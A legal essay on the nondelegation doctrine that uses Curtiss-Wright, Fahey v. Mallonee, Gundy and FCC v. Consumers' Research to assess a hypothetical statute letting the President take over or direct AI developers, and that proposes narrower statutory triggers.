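Another premise is that Congress is only adding to powers the President already has in this field. The main authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp* (1936), decided a year and a half after *Schechter*. Bolivia and Paraguay were at war over the Chaco region. Congress had let Roosevelt ban arms sales to them if he found that a ban "may contribute to the reestablishment of peace," and prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to sell Bolivia fifteen machine guns. The trial court threw out the charge, and the two 1935 decisions had strengthened the company's case, according to Lofgren in *Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation, United States v. 299 U.S. 304 (1936)*.

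The Supreme Court reinstated the indictment. Justice George Sutherland declined to decide whether the resolution would have been valid if it had concerned only domestic affairs. In foreign affairs, he wrote, Congress must often leave the President more discretion, because he negotiates with other countries and has information that Congress lacks. Sutherland also described a broad presidential power over foreign relations that does not depend on Congress.

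Critics object mostly to that last step. The entry on the case in the Schlager Group's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* complains that Sutherland went far beyond the narrow delegation question in front of him. Cotter, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936)*, observes that later Courts have not fully adopted his view of executive power, although presidents often cite it. Justice Jackson, in *Youngstown*, called much of the opinion dictum, meaning remarks that the decision did not need. The narrower holding on delegation has held up better, and the government could point out that the law banned sales made inside the United States. But the buyers were foreign governments at war. A similar law about selling AI models or chips abroad would have *Curtiss-Wright* behind it, while an order telling a California company what to research would not. The government would answer that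 competition with China makes all frontier AI a foreign-affairs matter. A court that accepted this would have trouble finding any large industry that was still domestic. (Judges face a similar problem with a proposed foreign-affairs exception to the major questions doctrine.)

The claim that courts are bad at judging threats to national security is as true in peace as in war, and a judge would probably hesitate to second-guess a President who said that a model endangered the country. But the claim also helps the developer. Stone upheld price control partly because a court could check the Administrator's work. If no court will review the President's finding, as White held in *Dakota Central*, then only the statute's text limits him, and the specimen's text sets almost no limits.

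The last premise is that an emergency power is temporary. All the main wartime laws here were set to end with a treaty, on a certain date or when the war ended. The Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* reproduces a statement in which Wilson accepted that his control of these systems would end by operation of law. The specimen has no end point, and no peace treaty will mark the end of the danger from AI. Congress could easily fix this by making the power expire unless it votes to renew it.

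The government can defend the clause without relying on war. Most of the laws Stone compared with price control were peacetime laws, such as the one that let regulators govern radio networks as the "public interest, convenience or necessity" required. If phrases like that are specific enough, "necessary for the national security" may be too. But under the radio law, an agency regulated stations that stayed in private hands. Of the cases Stone cited, only *Dakota Central* involved the government taking possession of whole companies and running them, and White had rested that decision on the war power.

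## Fahey v. Mallonee (1947): a takeover statute with no written standard

In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court also upheld a federal takeover of a private company, this time without relying on the war power. The company was a savings and loan association, a kind of bank that takes deposits and lends mainly to home buyers. In 1933 Congress let a federal board put such an association under a conservator, an official who preserves and runs a firm in place of its managers, but did not specify when the board could do so. The case is therefore the closest thing the government has to a peacetime precedent for the specimen clause.

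### The seizure in Long Beach

The Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association started in 1934 with about $7,500 in assets and had about $26 million by 1946, under the same president and board. It was solvent, with $1.3 million in reserves and undivided profits. On May 20, 1946, its federal supervisors appointed a conservator, A. V. Ammann, without notice or a hearing, and he took possession at once. The supervisors said the managers were unfit, were running the association unlawfully and unsafely, and were endangering its members and creditors.

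The supervisors relied on section 5(d) of the Home Owners' Loan Act, which gave the board "full power to provide in the rules and regulations herein authorized" for reorganizing, merging or liquidating associations. This included the power to appoint a conservator, or a receiver, who closes a firm down and pays its creditors. Congress attached no conditions to these powers.

Shareholders sued on the association's behalf, and a three-judge federal court in California ruled for them without a trial in *Mallonee v. Fahey* (1946). Judge Orr looked for the three things Hughes had looked for in the hot oil case: a policy, a standard and a required finding. He found none. He wrote that the only limits on the board were those it might choose to put on itself. Orr also objected that the Act required no hearing, and pointed to a Los Angeles institution with $43 million in assets that had been merged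 out of existence without one. The court removed Ammann, gave the association back to its managers, and barred the supervisors from holding the hearing they had by then agreed to give.

Orr read the text correctly. Section 5(d) contains less guidance than the specimen, which at least names national security as the purpose of a takeover.

### Why the Supreme Court reversed

Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote his *Youngstown* concurrence five years later, conceded that explicit standards might have been desirable but upheld section 5(d) without them.

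Justice Jackson first distinguished the case from the two 1935 decisions, Panama Refining and Schechter Poultry. Both involved power to create new crimes and to make new rules in fields with no settled law, and in Schechter private groups shared that power. Section 5(d) carried no criminal penalties. It covered one type of business, which the federal government had created, insured and aided, and it dealt with mismanagement, a problem "as old as banking enterprise."

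Jackson then relied on custom. Governments had regulated banking longer than almost any other business, and supervisors in many states had developed well-defined practices for appointing conservators and receivers. Courts also had long experience judging how managers run companies. So the board did not have to invent the grounds for a takeover or the remedy.

The board had also issued regulations listing ten grounds for a takeover. Some were financial, such as insolvency or failure to pay debts. Others concerned conduct, such as refusing to open the books to an examiner or disobeying a lawful order. The vaguest covered "unsafe" operation and "unfit" management. The appointment order had to state which ground applied, and the association then had fourteen days to demand a hearing. Jackson observed that the ten grounds were the usual ones in banking law, citing federal statutes and those of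 five states. Against that background, he thought the regulations were explicit enough for a court to apply.

Orr objected that regulations cannot rescue a statute when the official who holds the power wrote them. The Supreme Court agreed with the principle behind this objection in a 2001 case about air quality standards. It held that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by adopting its own limits, because choosing the limits would itself be an exercise of legislative power. The Court explained *Fahey* as a case in which Congress had implicitly built customary practice into the statute, and the regulations merely reflected that practice. On this reading, the outcome in *Fahey* depends almost entirely on the custom, because without it the ten grounds would have been only the board's own ideas.

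Jackson also relied on custom to reject the complaint that there was no hearing before the seizure. He called seizing first and holding a hearing afterwards "a drastic procedure," but bank supervisors had almost always acted this way because depositors may withdraw their money as soon as they hear of an investigation.

Jackson's last reason was the association's charter. The managers had obtained it under the 1933 Act, and it made the association subject to that Act and to valid regulations under it. Jackson held that neither the association nor the shareholders suing in its name could keep the benefits of the charter while attacking the only provision that let anyone close or conserve the association. This part of the opinion concerns who may challenge the law, and it would not make a bad delegation valid. Justice Wiley Rutledge declined to join it and agreed only that section 5(d) was constitutional.

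The Court did not decide whether the managers had done anything wrong. The supervisors had made serious charges against them, including that a director had unlawfully removed a $50,000 cashier's check during an examination. Because the plaintiffs had blocked the hearing, Jackson assumed that the supervisors could prove their case. He left open whether a court could review the board's decision after a hearing.

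### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress later stopped relying on custom. By 2006, the provision at issue in *Fahey* required the responsible official to determine that at least one ground on a statutory list existed, according to the U.S. District Court's opinion in *United Western Bank v. Office of Thrift Supervision*. The association could then sue within 30 days.

Congress used the same pattern in 2008 for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally chartered companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. The law, codified as *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, lets the Federal Housing Finance Agency become a company's conservator or receiver on any of twelve grounds, ranging from insolvency to concealing records. The company has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the agency, and the court must decide on the merits. Once in charge, the agency can run the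 whole business. As conservator, it may take actions "necessary to put the regulated entity in a sound and solvent condition" and appropriate to carry on the business and preserve its property.

The agency took over both companies in 2008. Four years later, acting on their behalf, it changed their funding agreement with the Treasury. Three shareholders sued, claiming the change would cause the value of their shares to collapse. They argued, among other things, that Congress had delegated too much power.

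The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2018), rejected that argument mainly on a ground that Jackson had not used. Judge Patrick Schiltz reasoned that a conservator takes the legal place of the private company, and that renegotiating the company's debts is ordinary work for a conservator. He concluded that the agency had exercised no governmental power, so the nondelegation doctrine did not apply. He added that the law contained an intelligible principle in any case.

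On appeal, the Eighth Circuit's *Bhatti v. FHFA* (2021) relied on the intelligible principle alone. Judge Duane Benton called the test a "low threshold." Congress had told the agency to act as a conservator, whose mission is to rehabilitate the company, and had described the permitted actions. The agency could also favor its own interests, and so the public's, over the company's. Benton treated this as one more goal that Congress had set, which did not make the instructions unintelligible. (In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit's *Daisey Trust v. FHFA* (2026) rejected another delegation challenge to the same law, but it concerned the fees that fund the agency.)

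The Eighth Circuit did not cite *Fahey*, though it reasoned similarly in one respect, finding part of the guidance in the existing meaning of the word "conservator." But Congress had also specified the grounds, purpose and powers in that statute, so the Eighth Circuit's decision is poor evidence that a court today would uphold a statute with as little written guidance as section 5(d).

*Bhatti* is more useful to a drafter who wants to keep the specimen's power to "direct" a developer. A conservator of Fannie Mae can give almost any order its owners could, but only for the purposes Congress named.

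The government might also use Schiltz's argument to say that a federal manager of an AI company would merely exercise the owners' powers, but the argument fits poorly. The conservator in his case had signed a financing contract on the companies' behalf, whereas a President who took over a developer for national security would be using the company for the government's purposes. The argument is weaker still if the President leaves the owners in place and sends them orders, because then he is not exercising their powers.

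### Jackson's reasons applied to AI developers

Some of Jackson's reasons help the government, because the specimen, like the statute in Fahey, covers a single type of business and creates no crimes. His other reasons don't apply well to the specimen.

AI developers are ordinary companies formed under state law and hold no federal charter, so a developer that challenged the specimen would not be attacking the law that created it. The federal government also does not insure a developer's customers as it insures depositors. Congress could try to create a similar bargain through licensing of the kind in the MONITOR Act, with a license stating that its holder accepts the possibility of a conservator. But a company that needs a license to stay in business has less choice than one that seeks a federal charter for its advantages, and a court might not treat its acceptance as a reason to bar the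 suit. Even if the court did bar the suit, the developer would only lose its right to object.

The larger gap is the lack of any custom for a conservator to follow. In 1946 a bank conservator knew roughly what the job was: protect the depositors, collect the loans and keep the assets from disappearing. Nobody has comparable experience as conservator of an AI developer. That conservator would have to decide, without past practice as a guide, whether to let a training run finish and whether to keep selling access to a model that customers depend on but that may be dangerous. Jackson contrasted bank supervision with making new crimes "in uncharted fields," and AI is much closer to an uncharted field than banking was.

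The word "unsafe" shows the difference. Bank regulators used the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice" for decades before the OCC and FDIC gave it a binding regulatory definition in August 2026, the first ever according to the law firm Crowell's client alert *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). The phrase worked without a definition because bankers and examiners broadly shared an idea of prudent banking, and the new definition still depends on that idea. To qualify, a practice must be contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation," according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The definition also refers to material harm to the bank's finances or a risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, which an examiner can estimate in dollars.

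An AI developer could be called "unsafe" because its model would help someone make a weapon, because its model ignores its operators' instructions, or because its data center is poorly secured, even if the model itself is harmless. Experts disagree about how to measure most of these risks and how much risk is too much. A judge deciding whether the President had used the word correctly would have no generally accepted standard to consult.

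Jackson's defense of seizing first and holding a hearing later does apply to AI companies. A developer that knew a takeover was coming could copy its models' files or move them abroad, much as depositors could empty a bank. That is a good reason for Congress to allow seizure before a hearing, but it doesn't help identify which developers the government may seize.

### Could safety frameworks supply the missing practice?

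The government could reply that a practice is now forming in the AI industry. Several frontier developers publish safety frameworks that identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. The frameworks overlap a good deal, and usually cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Federal testers have examined some models before release, and the outside audits that the White House has demanded would add to the record. A court could use this material to give "unsafe" at least a core meaning. Courts do read broad words in context, as the Supreme Court did in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* when it used the rest of the telecommunications statute to interpret them.

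The reply has some force and will have more if the frameworks converge and testing becomes routine. But the custom in *Fahey* came from public supervisors acting under statutes, while the companies write the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. If Congress set the legal standard as whatever the frameworks say at any given time, Hughes's objection to the poultry code would apply. A company could also protect itself by publishing a weaker framework.

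The frameworks also don't indicate when federal officials should replace a company's management, a decision for which bank supervisors had customs. A framework may call for a company to add safeguards or hold back a model. A government test may show that the model can do something dangerous, but it doesn't indicate when to replace the management either.

Congress could borrow from current practice if it specified what it was borrowing. For example, it could allow a takeover only after a federal laboratory had found in writing, using a published test, that a model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the developer had failed to secure it. Congress could adopt the industry's own thresholds by copying them into the law or citing a dated version. It could also let an agency update the tests, provided the law stated which dangers they must measure and how serious a danger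 had to be.

Some of the banking grounds for takeover, such as refusing an inspection, hiding records and disobeying a final order, could apply to AI developers with little change, although Congress would first have to authorize someone to inspect developers and issue orders. The financial grounds would also transfer easily, but they wouldn't address the main concern, because a profitable developer can still be dangerous.

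The conservator of a mortgage company aims to make it "sound and solvent," a standard that also roughly marks when the job is done. Congress would have to write an equivalent goal for an AI developer, because neither frameworks nor tests can supply one. The goal could be to secure a specified model and correct the failure that led to the takeover. Congress would also have to require the government to return the company once that goal is met.

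## Gundy v. United States (2019): the stricter tests some justices prefer

The Supreme Court has not struck down a delegation to a federal official under the nondelegation doctrine since 1935, and several justices think the Court has been too lenient. Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a case about a sex offender registry. Justice Clarence Thomas has a different test, which he restated in February 2026. Neither test is law, but a control statute that passed both would be much safer than one that relied on *Fahey*.

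### One sentence for 500,000 people

In 2006 Congress required people convicted of sex offenses to register in every state where they lived, worked or studied. It wrote more than 20 pages of rules for future offenders, with deadlines and three tiers of seriousness. For the more than 500,000 people already convicted, it wrote one sentence, which gave the Attorney General "the authority to specify the applicability" of the requirements to them and to make rules for registering them.

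In February 2007 the Attorney General applied the requirements to all of them. Herman Gundy had pleaded guilty in Maryland in 2005 to sexually assaulting a minor. After his release from prison he moved to New York and did not register, and a court convicted him of that failure, a crime that carries up to ten years. He argued that Congress had unlawfully let the nation's chief prosecutor decide whether the law applied to him. He lost by five votes to three, but no opinion had a majority. (Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part.)

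Justice Elena Kagan wrote for herself and Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor. She began by interpreting the statute, because a court can't judge a delegation until it knows what Congress delegated. She conceded that the Court would face a nondelegation question if the Attorney General could freely choose whether to register these people. But she read the sentence as ordering him to register them as soon as feasible. He could decide only how to handle practical problems, such as how to apply the rule that offenders register before leaving prison to the many who had already left.

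Kagan found this meaning mostly outside the sentence. Congress had announced a "comprehensive" national system and defined a sex offender as anyone who "was convicted" of a sex offense. Members had also complained in debate about 100,000 offenders missing from state registries. She thought the delegation, read this way, was small compared with others the Court had upheld, such as the power to regulate in the "public interest."

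Gorsuch replied that the sentence did not mention feasibility and that, even if it had, the word could refer to technical, economic, administrative or political feasibility. In an earlier case, the government had told the Court that the law did not require the Attorney General to act at all. Gorsuch also complained that successive Attorneys General had changed their minds about whom to register. Kagan answered that those changes appeared in guidelines for state funding, and that the rule for offenders had stayed the same.

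Gorsuch's reading fits the sentence better, though Kagan's is the one that fits the rest of the act. Kagan's method uses the rest of an act to narrow a clause, but the specimen clause stands alone, so even a sympathetic judge would have almost nothing to narrow it with. If Congress put the clause in a longer law whose stated purpose was to prevent AI systems from causing mass casualties, a court could use that purpose to narrow "necessary for the national security."

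Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote in a one-page opinion. He said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if a majority were willing, but he thought it would be "freakish" to single out this provision without one. That left the stricter test one vote short, with Kavanaugh's view unknown. In 2025 a majority that included Kavanaugh kept the intelligible principle test, as The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* reported.

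### What Gorsuch would let Congress delegate

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Thomas joined Gorsuch's dissent. Gorsuch wrote that the framers understood legislative power as the power to adopt general rules for the future conduct of private persons. In his view, they made lawmaking slow so that a new rule would need wide support and voters would know whom to blame for it, and letting Congress pass the job to one official would remove those protections. He identified three kinds of decision that Congress may still leave to others.

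Once Congress has made the policy decisions about private conduct, it may let another branch "fill up the details." These details can be minor, like the design of tax stamps for margarine packages, or important, like the rules for using public forests, which Congress let the Secretary of Agriculture write to protect the forests from destruction. Either way, Congress must set standards definite enough for the courts and the public to tell whether the official has followed them. Gorsuch took that requirement from *Yakus*, which upheld wartime price control.

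Congress may also write a rule and make its application depend on whether the executive finds a certain fact. For example, Congress made the Brooklyn Bridge lawful on condition that the Secretary of War found it would not interfere with navigation on the East River.

Finally, Congress may give the President or the courts wide discretion over matters that fall partly within their constitutional powers. Gorsuch's examples include foreign affairs, court procedure and military justice.

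Gorsuch kept the phrase "intelligible principle" but gave it a stricter meaning. A court would ask whether the statute gives the executive only factual findings to make, whether it sets out the facts to consider and the criteria for judging them, and, most importantly, whether Congress made the policy judgments. He thought the 1922 tariff law in *J. W. Hampton* arguably passed, since Congress had chosen the policy of equalizing production costs. He said lawyers began using the phrase to defend much looser laws only in the late 1940s, citing *Lichter*, the excessive-profits case, as an example.

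The registration law failed every test. Congress had made no policy decision about earlier offenders, required no finding, and legislated on a subject over which the President has no power of his own. Gorsuch wrote that Congress could instead have required every earlier offender to register and let the Attorney General exempt those who posed no imminent hazard to public safety. It could have told him to consider, for instance, how long ago a person had last offended.

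Gorsuch borrowed the words "imminent hazard" from a drug law that the Court upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991). That law let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety," but only after considering the history and pattern of the drug's abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse was, and the risk to public health. Gorsuch thought *Touby* might have begun to return the Court to the right questions.

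*Touby* also shows how hard Gorsuch's test is to apply, because whether a drug is an "imminent hazard" is partly a fact and partly a judgment about how much risk to accept. Gorsuch admitted that it can be difficult to tell what counts as a detail, and a future majority that adopted his test would have to draw that line case by case. Kagan warned more bluntly that if this registration law was unconstitutional, then so was most of the government.

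### The Brig Aurora and Field v. Clark

The fact-finding category goes back to a case about a shipment from Liverpool. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France interfered with American trade, and in 1809 Congress banned imports from both countries. On May 1, 1810, the day the ban expired, Congress provided that if either country changed its edicts so that they no longer violated American neutral commerce, the President would proclaim that fact. If the other country did not do the same within three months, the ban would again apply to it.

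President Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had changed its edicts. The brig *Aurora* sailed from Liverpool in December and reached New Orleans in February 1811, where officials seized its cargo. In *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813), the owner's lawyer argued before the Supreme Court that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The government's lawyer replied that Congress had only specified what would count as evidence of a fact.

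Justice William Johnson agreed with the government in a single sentence, which said he could see no reason why Congress should not revive the ban "either expressly or conditionally, as their judgment should direct." One sentence is weak support for a constitutional category. The statute is more useful than the opinion, because Congress wrote the ban itself, named the two countries and described the event that would revive it. Even so, Madison had to use some judgment to decide that foreign edicts no longer violated American commerce.

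The Supreme Court gave a fuller explanation in *Field v. Clark* (1892), which concerned the 1890 tariff on sugar, coffee and other goods. The President was to suspend duty-free imports of these goods from any country whose own duties he might "deem" unreasonable, and Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, read "deemed" as "found." Once the President found unequal duties, he had to act, and Congress had already set the rates that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee and ten on tea. He could decide only how long the suspension would last. Harlan therefore called him "the mere agent of the law-making department."

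Justice Lucius Lamar and Chief Justice Melville Fuller thought this part of the tariff unconstitutional, though they agreed with the result because the rest of the law could stand without it. They wrote that Congress had defined the event and prescribed the consequences in the *Aurora* statute, whereas the 1890 law let the President decide what was unreasonable and how long the new duties would apply.

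They were right that "unreasonable" isn't a fact in the way the repeal of an edict is. Harlan's better argument was about the consequence. Congress had specified it so precisely that even a loose finding gave the President little room to make policy.

### Thomas's line

Although Thomas joined Gorsuch in *Gundy*, he has his own theory, which he set out in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), a Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the national passenger railroad. He argued that only Congress can make "generally applicable rules of private conduct." Blackman (2015), in *Thomas*, highlighted a passage in which Thomas called it a mistake to let officials exercise any policy judgment in making such rules.

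Justice Thomas returned to the subject in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), where the majority held that an emergency-powers law did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. In a separate dissent that no other justice joined, he argued that the nondelegation doctrine protects only "core legislative power," which he defined as the power to make "substantive rules setting the conditions for deprivations of life, liberty ..." In his view, Congress can't delegate that power even in unambiguous words, but it may delegate its other powers freely.

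Thomas derives the line partly from the Due Process Clause, which bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In his reading, the founders meant that the government may take these things only under a law the legislature has made. The core includes the powers to regulate commerce among the states and to impose internal taxes. Raising armies, granting copyrights, disposing of federal property and regulating foreign trade fall outside it. He considers importing goods a privilege, so a duty on imports takes away nothing the importer had a right to.

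Thomas's best evidence is that early Congresses let President Washington borrow up to $12 million, raise 2,000 troops and write the rules for licensed trade with Native Americans. He also cites James Madison's proposal at the Constitutional Convention to let the President carry out powers delegated by Congress if they were "not Legislative nor Judiciary in their nature." The delegates rejected the wording as unnecessary, and Thomas infers that they accepted the idea.

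Gorsuch answered Thomas in a concurrence in the same case. Article I vests "all legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress and then lists them without dividing them into two kinds. Madison and Alexander Hamilton both called powers on that list legislative, including powers that Thomas would let Congress give away. Gorsuch added that the Court's precedents have never depended on whether life, liberty or property was at stake. In *J. W. Hampton*, for instance, the Court reviewed a delegation of power over import duties, which Thomas's theory would have exempted. Gorsuch also worried that Congress might never get back the powers it had delegated.

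Thomas replied that people at the founding sometimes used "legislative" loosely, for any power that belonged to the legislature. That is possible, but to adopt his reading, a court would have to give the word a narrower meaning in Article I than Madison and Hamilton often gave it. Gorsuch has the stronger textual argument, but the early delegations are harder for him to explain.

### The founding-era dispute

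Legal scholars disagree about what the founding-era records show. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argued in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021) that the founders had no nondelegation doctrine of the modern kind. In their view, the founders believed a legislature could not give its power away permanently but could authorize others to make rules, since it could always take that authority back. Ilan Wurman replied in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that the founders thought some legislative power could not be delegated, even if they had trouble saying how much.

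Two early debates show why the evidence is hard to interpret. In the Second Congress, the House rejected a proposal to let the President establish postal routes largely as he liked. Gorsuch counts this as a nondelegation vote, and some members did object on that ground, but members might also have voted no to keep control over which towns got mail. In 1798, four representatives objected on constitutional grounds to letting the President raise an army of up to 10,000 men, but Congress passed the bill anyway. Gorsuch points out that nobody responded to the four by arguing that the doctrine didn't apply to armies, while Thomas stresses what Congress enacted.

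None of this early practice comes close to an open-ended power to take over domestic companies. The nearest example is the 1794 embargo law, which covered American-owned ships. But Thomas classifies it as a regulation of foreign commerce, so it doesn't help a President who wants to seize a data center in Virginia.

### Where a company seizure falls

Under Thomas's test, Congress could authorize a takeover of an AI developer, but it would have to write the conditions itself. A takeover deprives the owners of property, and it also restricts their liberty if the government gives them orders. The obvious source for such a law is the power over interstate commerce, which Thomas places among the core legislative powers that Congress cannot delegate.

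In 2015, Thomas objected to depriving people of property "on the basis of a rule (or a will) not enacted by the legislature." A President who seizes a company because he deems it necessary is acting on his will, so the objection would apply even if the government argued that taking over one company is only an executive act and not a "generally applicable" rule.

A more promising strategy would be to recast the law as an exercise of the war power, since the government could argue that it needs a developer's models to supply the armed forces. Thomas puts the power to raise and support armies outside the core, but he does so because it doesn't involve setting rules for taking away private rights. Confiscating a company does take away private rights, unlike recruiting 2,000 volunteers. The argument would probably persuade Thomas only if he looked at the clause of Article I that Congress cited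 and ignored what the law did to the owner.

A narrower law based on spending would be on firmer ground. Congress could let the President set conditions on federal contracts and on the use of federal land for data centers, including that the developer accept a temporary federal manager in an emergency. Under Thomas's theory, these benefits are privileges, so Congress could give the President wide discretion over the terms. The law would apply only to developers that wanted the benefits. Compensating an owner after an ordinary seizure would not make the seizure a form of spending, because the owner would still have lost the property involuntarily.

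Gorsuch's exception for powers that the President already holds also gives little support to a law authorizing federal control of AI companies. In *Youngstown* the Court held that the President had no power of his own to seize the steel mills, even during the Korean War. Gorsuch wrote in 2026 that the exception should not apply where a President gets his authority only from Congress.

### Two versions of the trigger

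The following version of the specimen clause replaces the President's judgment of necessity with a measurable fact and leaves the powers unchanged:

> Whenever a federal laboratory certifies that a developer is running an AI system that has failed the test in section 2, the President may take possession of, operate or direct that developer.

If section 2 names the danger, the test and the failing score, its trigger is at least as definite as the one in the *Aurora* statute and satisfies Gorsuch's questions about facts and criteria. The clause still fails his question about policy, because Congress has not decided the consequence of a failing score. The President may do nothing, shut the system down, or run the whole company and rewrite its research plans. In the *Aurora* case and in *Field*, the statute already specified the consequence.

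Congress could fix this by requiring the President to seize the computers running the failed system and keep the system off until it passes. But he would then have to act even against a developer that was already fixing the problem. A more flexible design would follow Gorsuch's suggestion for the registration law. Congress would forbid anyone to run a system that had failed the test, let the President grant exemptions on listed criteria, and authorize a seizure only to enforce the ban. Thomas might accept that design too, because Congress would have set the conditions on which a developer loses its property. He would be more troubled than Gorsuch if the laboratory chose the failing score. Gorsuch might treat the score as a detail, provided Congress had stated which danger mattered and how serious it had to be.

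The original specimen does badly under both theories. The government would cite *Field* and argue that "deems" means "finds." But the President in *Field* could compare foreign tariff schedules with American ones, while the specimen gives him nothing to compare. The drug law in *Touby* also used the word "necessary," but it listed factors to consider and allowed only a temporary ban. Lamar and Fuller's complaint about the 1890 tariff is stronger against the specimen, which also does not specify the consequence.

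Under the factual version, if a system passes the test but turns out to be dangerous in a way Congress did not think to measure, the President has no power to act until Congress passes another law. Neither justice's theory addresses this practical problem.

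## FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025): the test as it stands

The Supreme Court has already ruled on a law that had to keep up with changing telephone technology. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided on June 27, 2025, six justices upheld a charge on phone companies that pays for what Congress called an "evolving" level of service. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion applies the intelligible principle test at length. It also covers private bodies that help an agency do its work, so it matters for proposals to have outside evaluators check AI systems.

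### The charge on the phone bill

Serving a remote farm costs a phone company more than serving an apartment block, so an unregulated company has reason to neglect rural customers. In 1934 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make phone service available to all Americans at reasonable charges, a goal now known as universal service. For decades the FCC pursued this goal by keeping some rates high so that others could be low. A New York brokerage firm's long-distance charges, for example, helped pay for local service in the town of Fishkill.

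In 1996 Congress replaced most of these hidden subsidies with a fund that every company carrying interstate calls must pay into. The FCC spends the money on discounts for low-income households, on service in rural and other areas that are expensive to serve, and on connections for schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter it divides the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue to get a rate. At a rate of 25 percent, a company that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million, and it may pass the cost on to its customers.

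Congress set neither a rate nor a cap. The rate rose from below 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent by March 2025, partly because the revenue it applies to had shrunk. When the FCC proposed 25.2 percent for early 2022, a nonprofit called Consumers' Research asked it to set the rate at zero, arguing that the whole scheme was an unlawful delegation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the challengers, and the Supreme Court reversed by a vote of six to three.

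### What Congress must supply

Kagan assembled the test from older cases. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Congress must also provide standards that let courts and the public tell whether the agency has followed the law.

The more power Congress gives an agency, the more guidance it must provide. This rule comes from *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the air quality case in which the Court also explained *Fahey*. An agency needs little guidance to define a technical term such as "country elevators" (places that store grain), but it needs more to make a decision that will affect the entire national economy.

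Even then, the Court may not require Congress to be very specific. In *Whitman*, it upheld a law that told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health," reading "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary.

Kagan added that the Court reads such phrases in context. In a radio statute, for instance, "public interest" takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and does not mean the general welfare. Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means*, a June 2025 commentary, counts context as a separate limit on delegation. The commentary predicts that if the Court tightens the test, it will probably do so by enforcing the rule that greater powers need more guidance.

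### Why Congress did not need a number

Consumers' Research argued that the payments were taxes, and that Congress cannot delegate a power to raise revenue without setting a rate, a cap or something equivalent. Kagan replied that the Court had twice refused to make a special rule for taxes, in *J. W. Hampton* and in a 1989 case about pipeline charges. The proposed rule would also endanger other laws, such as the one that lets the Federal Reserve Board fund itself by charging the Federal Reserve Banks an amount "sufficient" to pay its estimated expenses.

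She also thought a numeric cap could fail to limit the agency. If Congress let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, vastly more than universal service costs, the law would pass the challengers' test without restraining the FCC.

The $5 trillion example is a useful warning for people who draft AI bills. These bills often contain one precise number, the amount of computing used to train a system. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations helps determine which companies a law covers, but it doesn't limit what the President may do to them.

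Congress had called for contributions "sufficient" to support universal service. The challengers read "sufficient" as only a minimum, which would have let the FCC collect as much as it liked. Kagan read it as a maximum too. She wrote that if you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrive, he has not followed your instructions. Likewise, the FCC would be breaking the law if it raised twice what it needed.

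That ceiling would be useless if the FCC could define universal service however it wanted, because it could then collect enough money for any program. So Kagan asked what the money had to be sufficient for. Congress had named the beneficiaries: people in rural and other high-cost areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Kagan also read the statute as generally letting the FCC subsidize a service only if a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it, everyone could get it at an affordable price, and it is essential to education, public health or public safety.

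### A definition that evolves

The 1996 statute describes universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC must establish periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the agency redefine its own job, and the FCC's record was some evidence for that. In 1996 the agency was debating whether to subsidize touch-tone phones. By 2011 it had moved on to broadband, and later it announced support for Wi-Fi on school buses.

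Kagan saw no constitutional problem. If Congress had defined universal service as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC may change which services it supports, but Congress fixed the criteria and the recipients. The FCC may also add principles, but only ones consistent with the rest of the statute.

This is the closest model the Court has approved for an AI threshold that moves. A fixed line may soon miss dangerous systems or catch harmless ones. Congress could instead fix the danger and let an agency update the technical definition, replacing the specimen's undefined word "advanced" with something like this:

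> Each year the Secretary of Commerce shall define "advanced artificial intelligence" by regulation. The definition may include a system only if the system can give substantial help in making a weapon able to kill more than 50 people and that help is not already publicly available.

The Secretary could change the tests or the computing threshold as methods improved, but could not add a system on the grounds that it displaced workers or that its developer had displeased the White House.

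The words "only if" matter because the statute itself tells the FCC to "consider" how far a service meets the criteria. For years the agency said it had to consider every criterion but did not have to find that each was met. Kagan held that a service must meet every one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, accused her of rewriting the law, and he had the better reading of "consider." A drafter should not count on a court to read "consider" as a requirement again.

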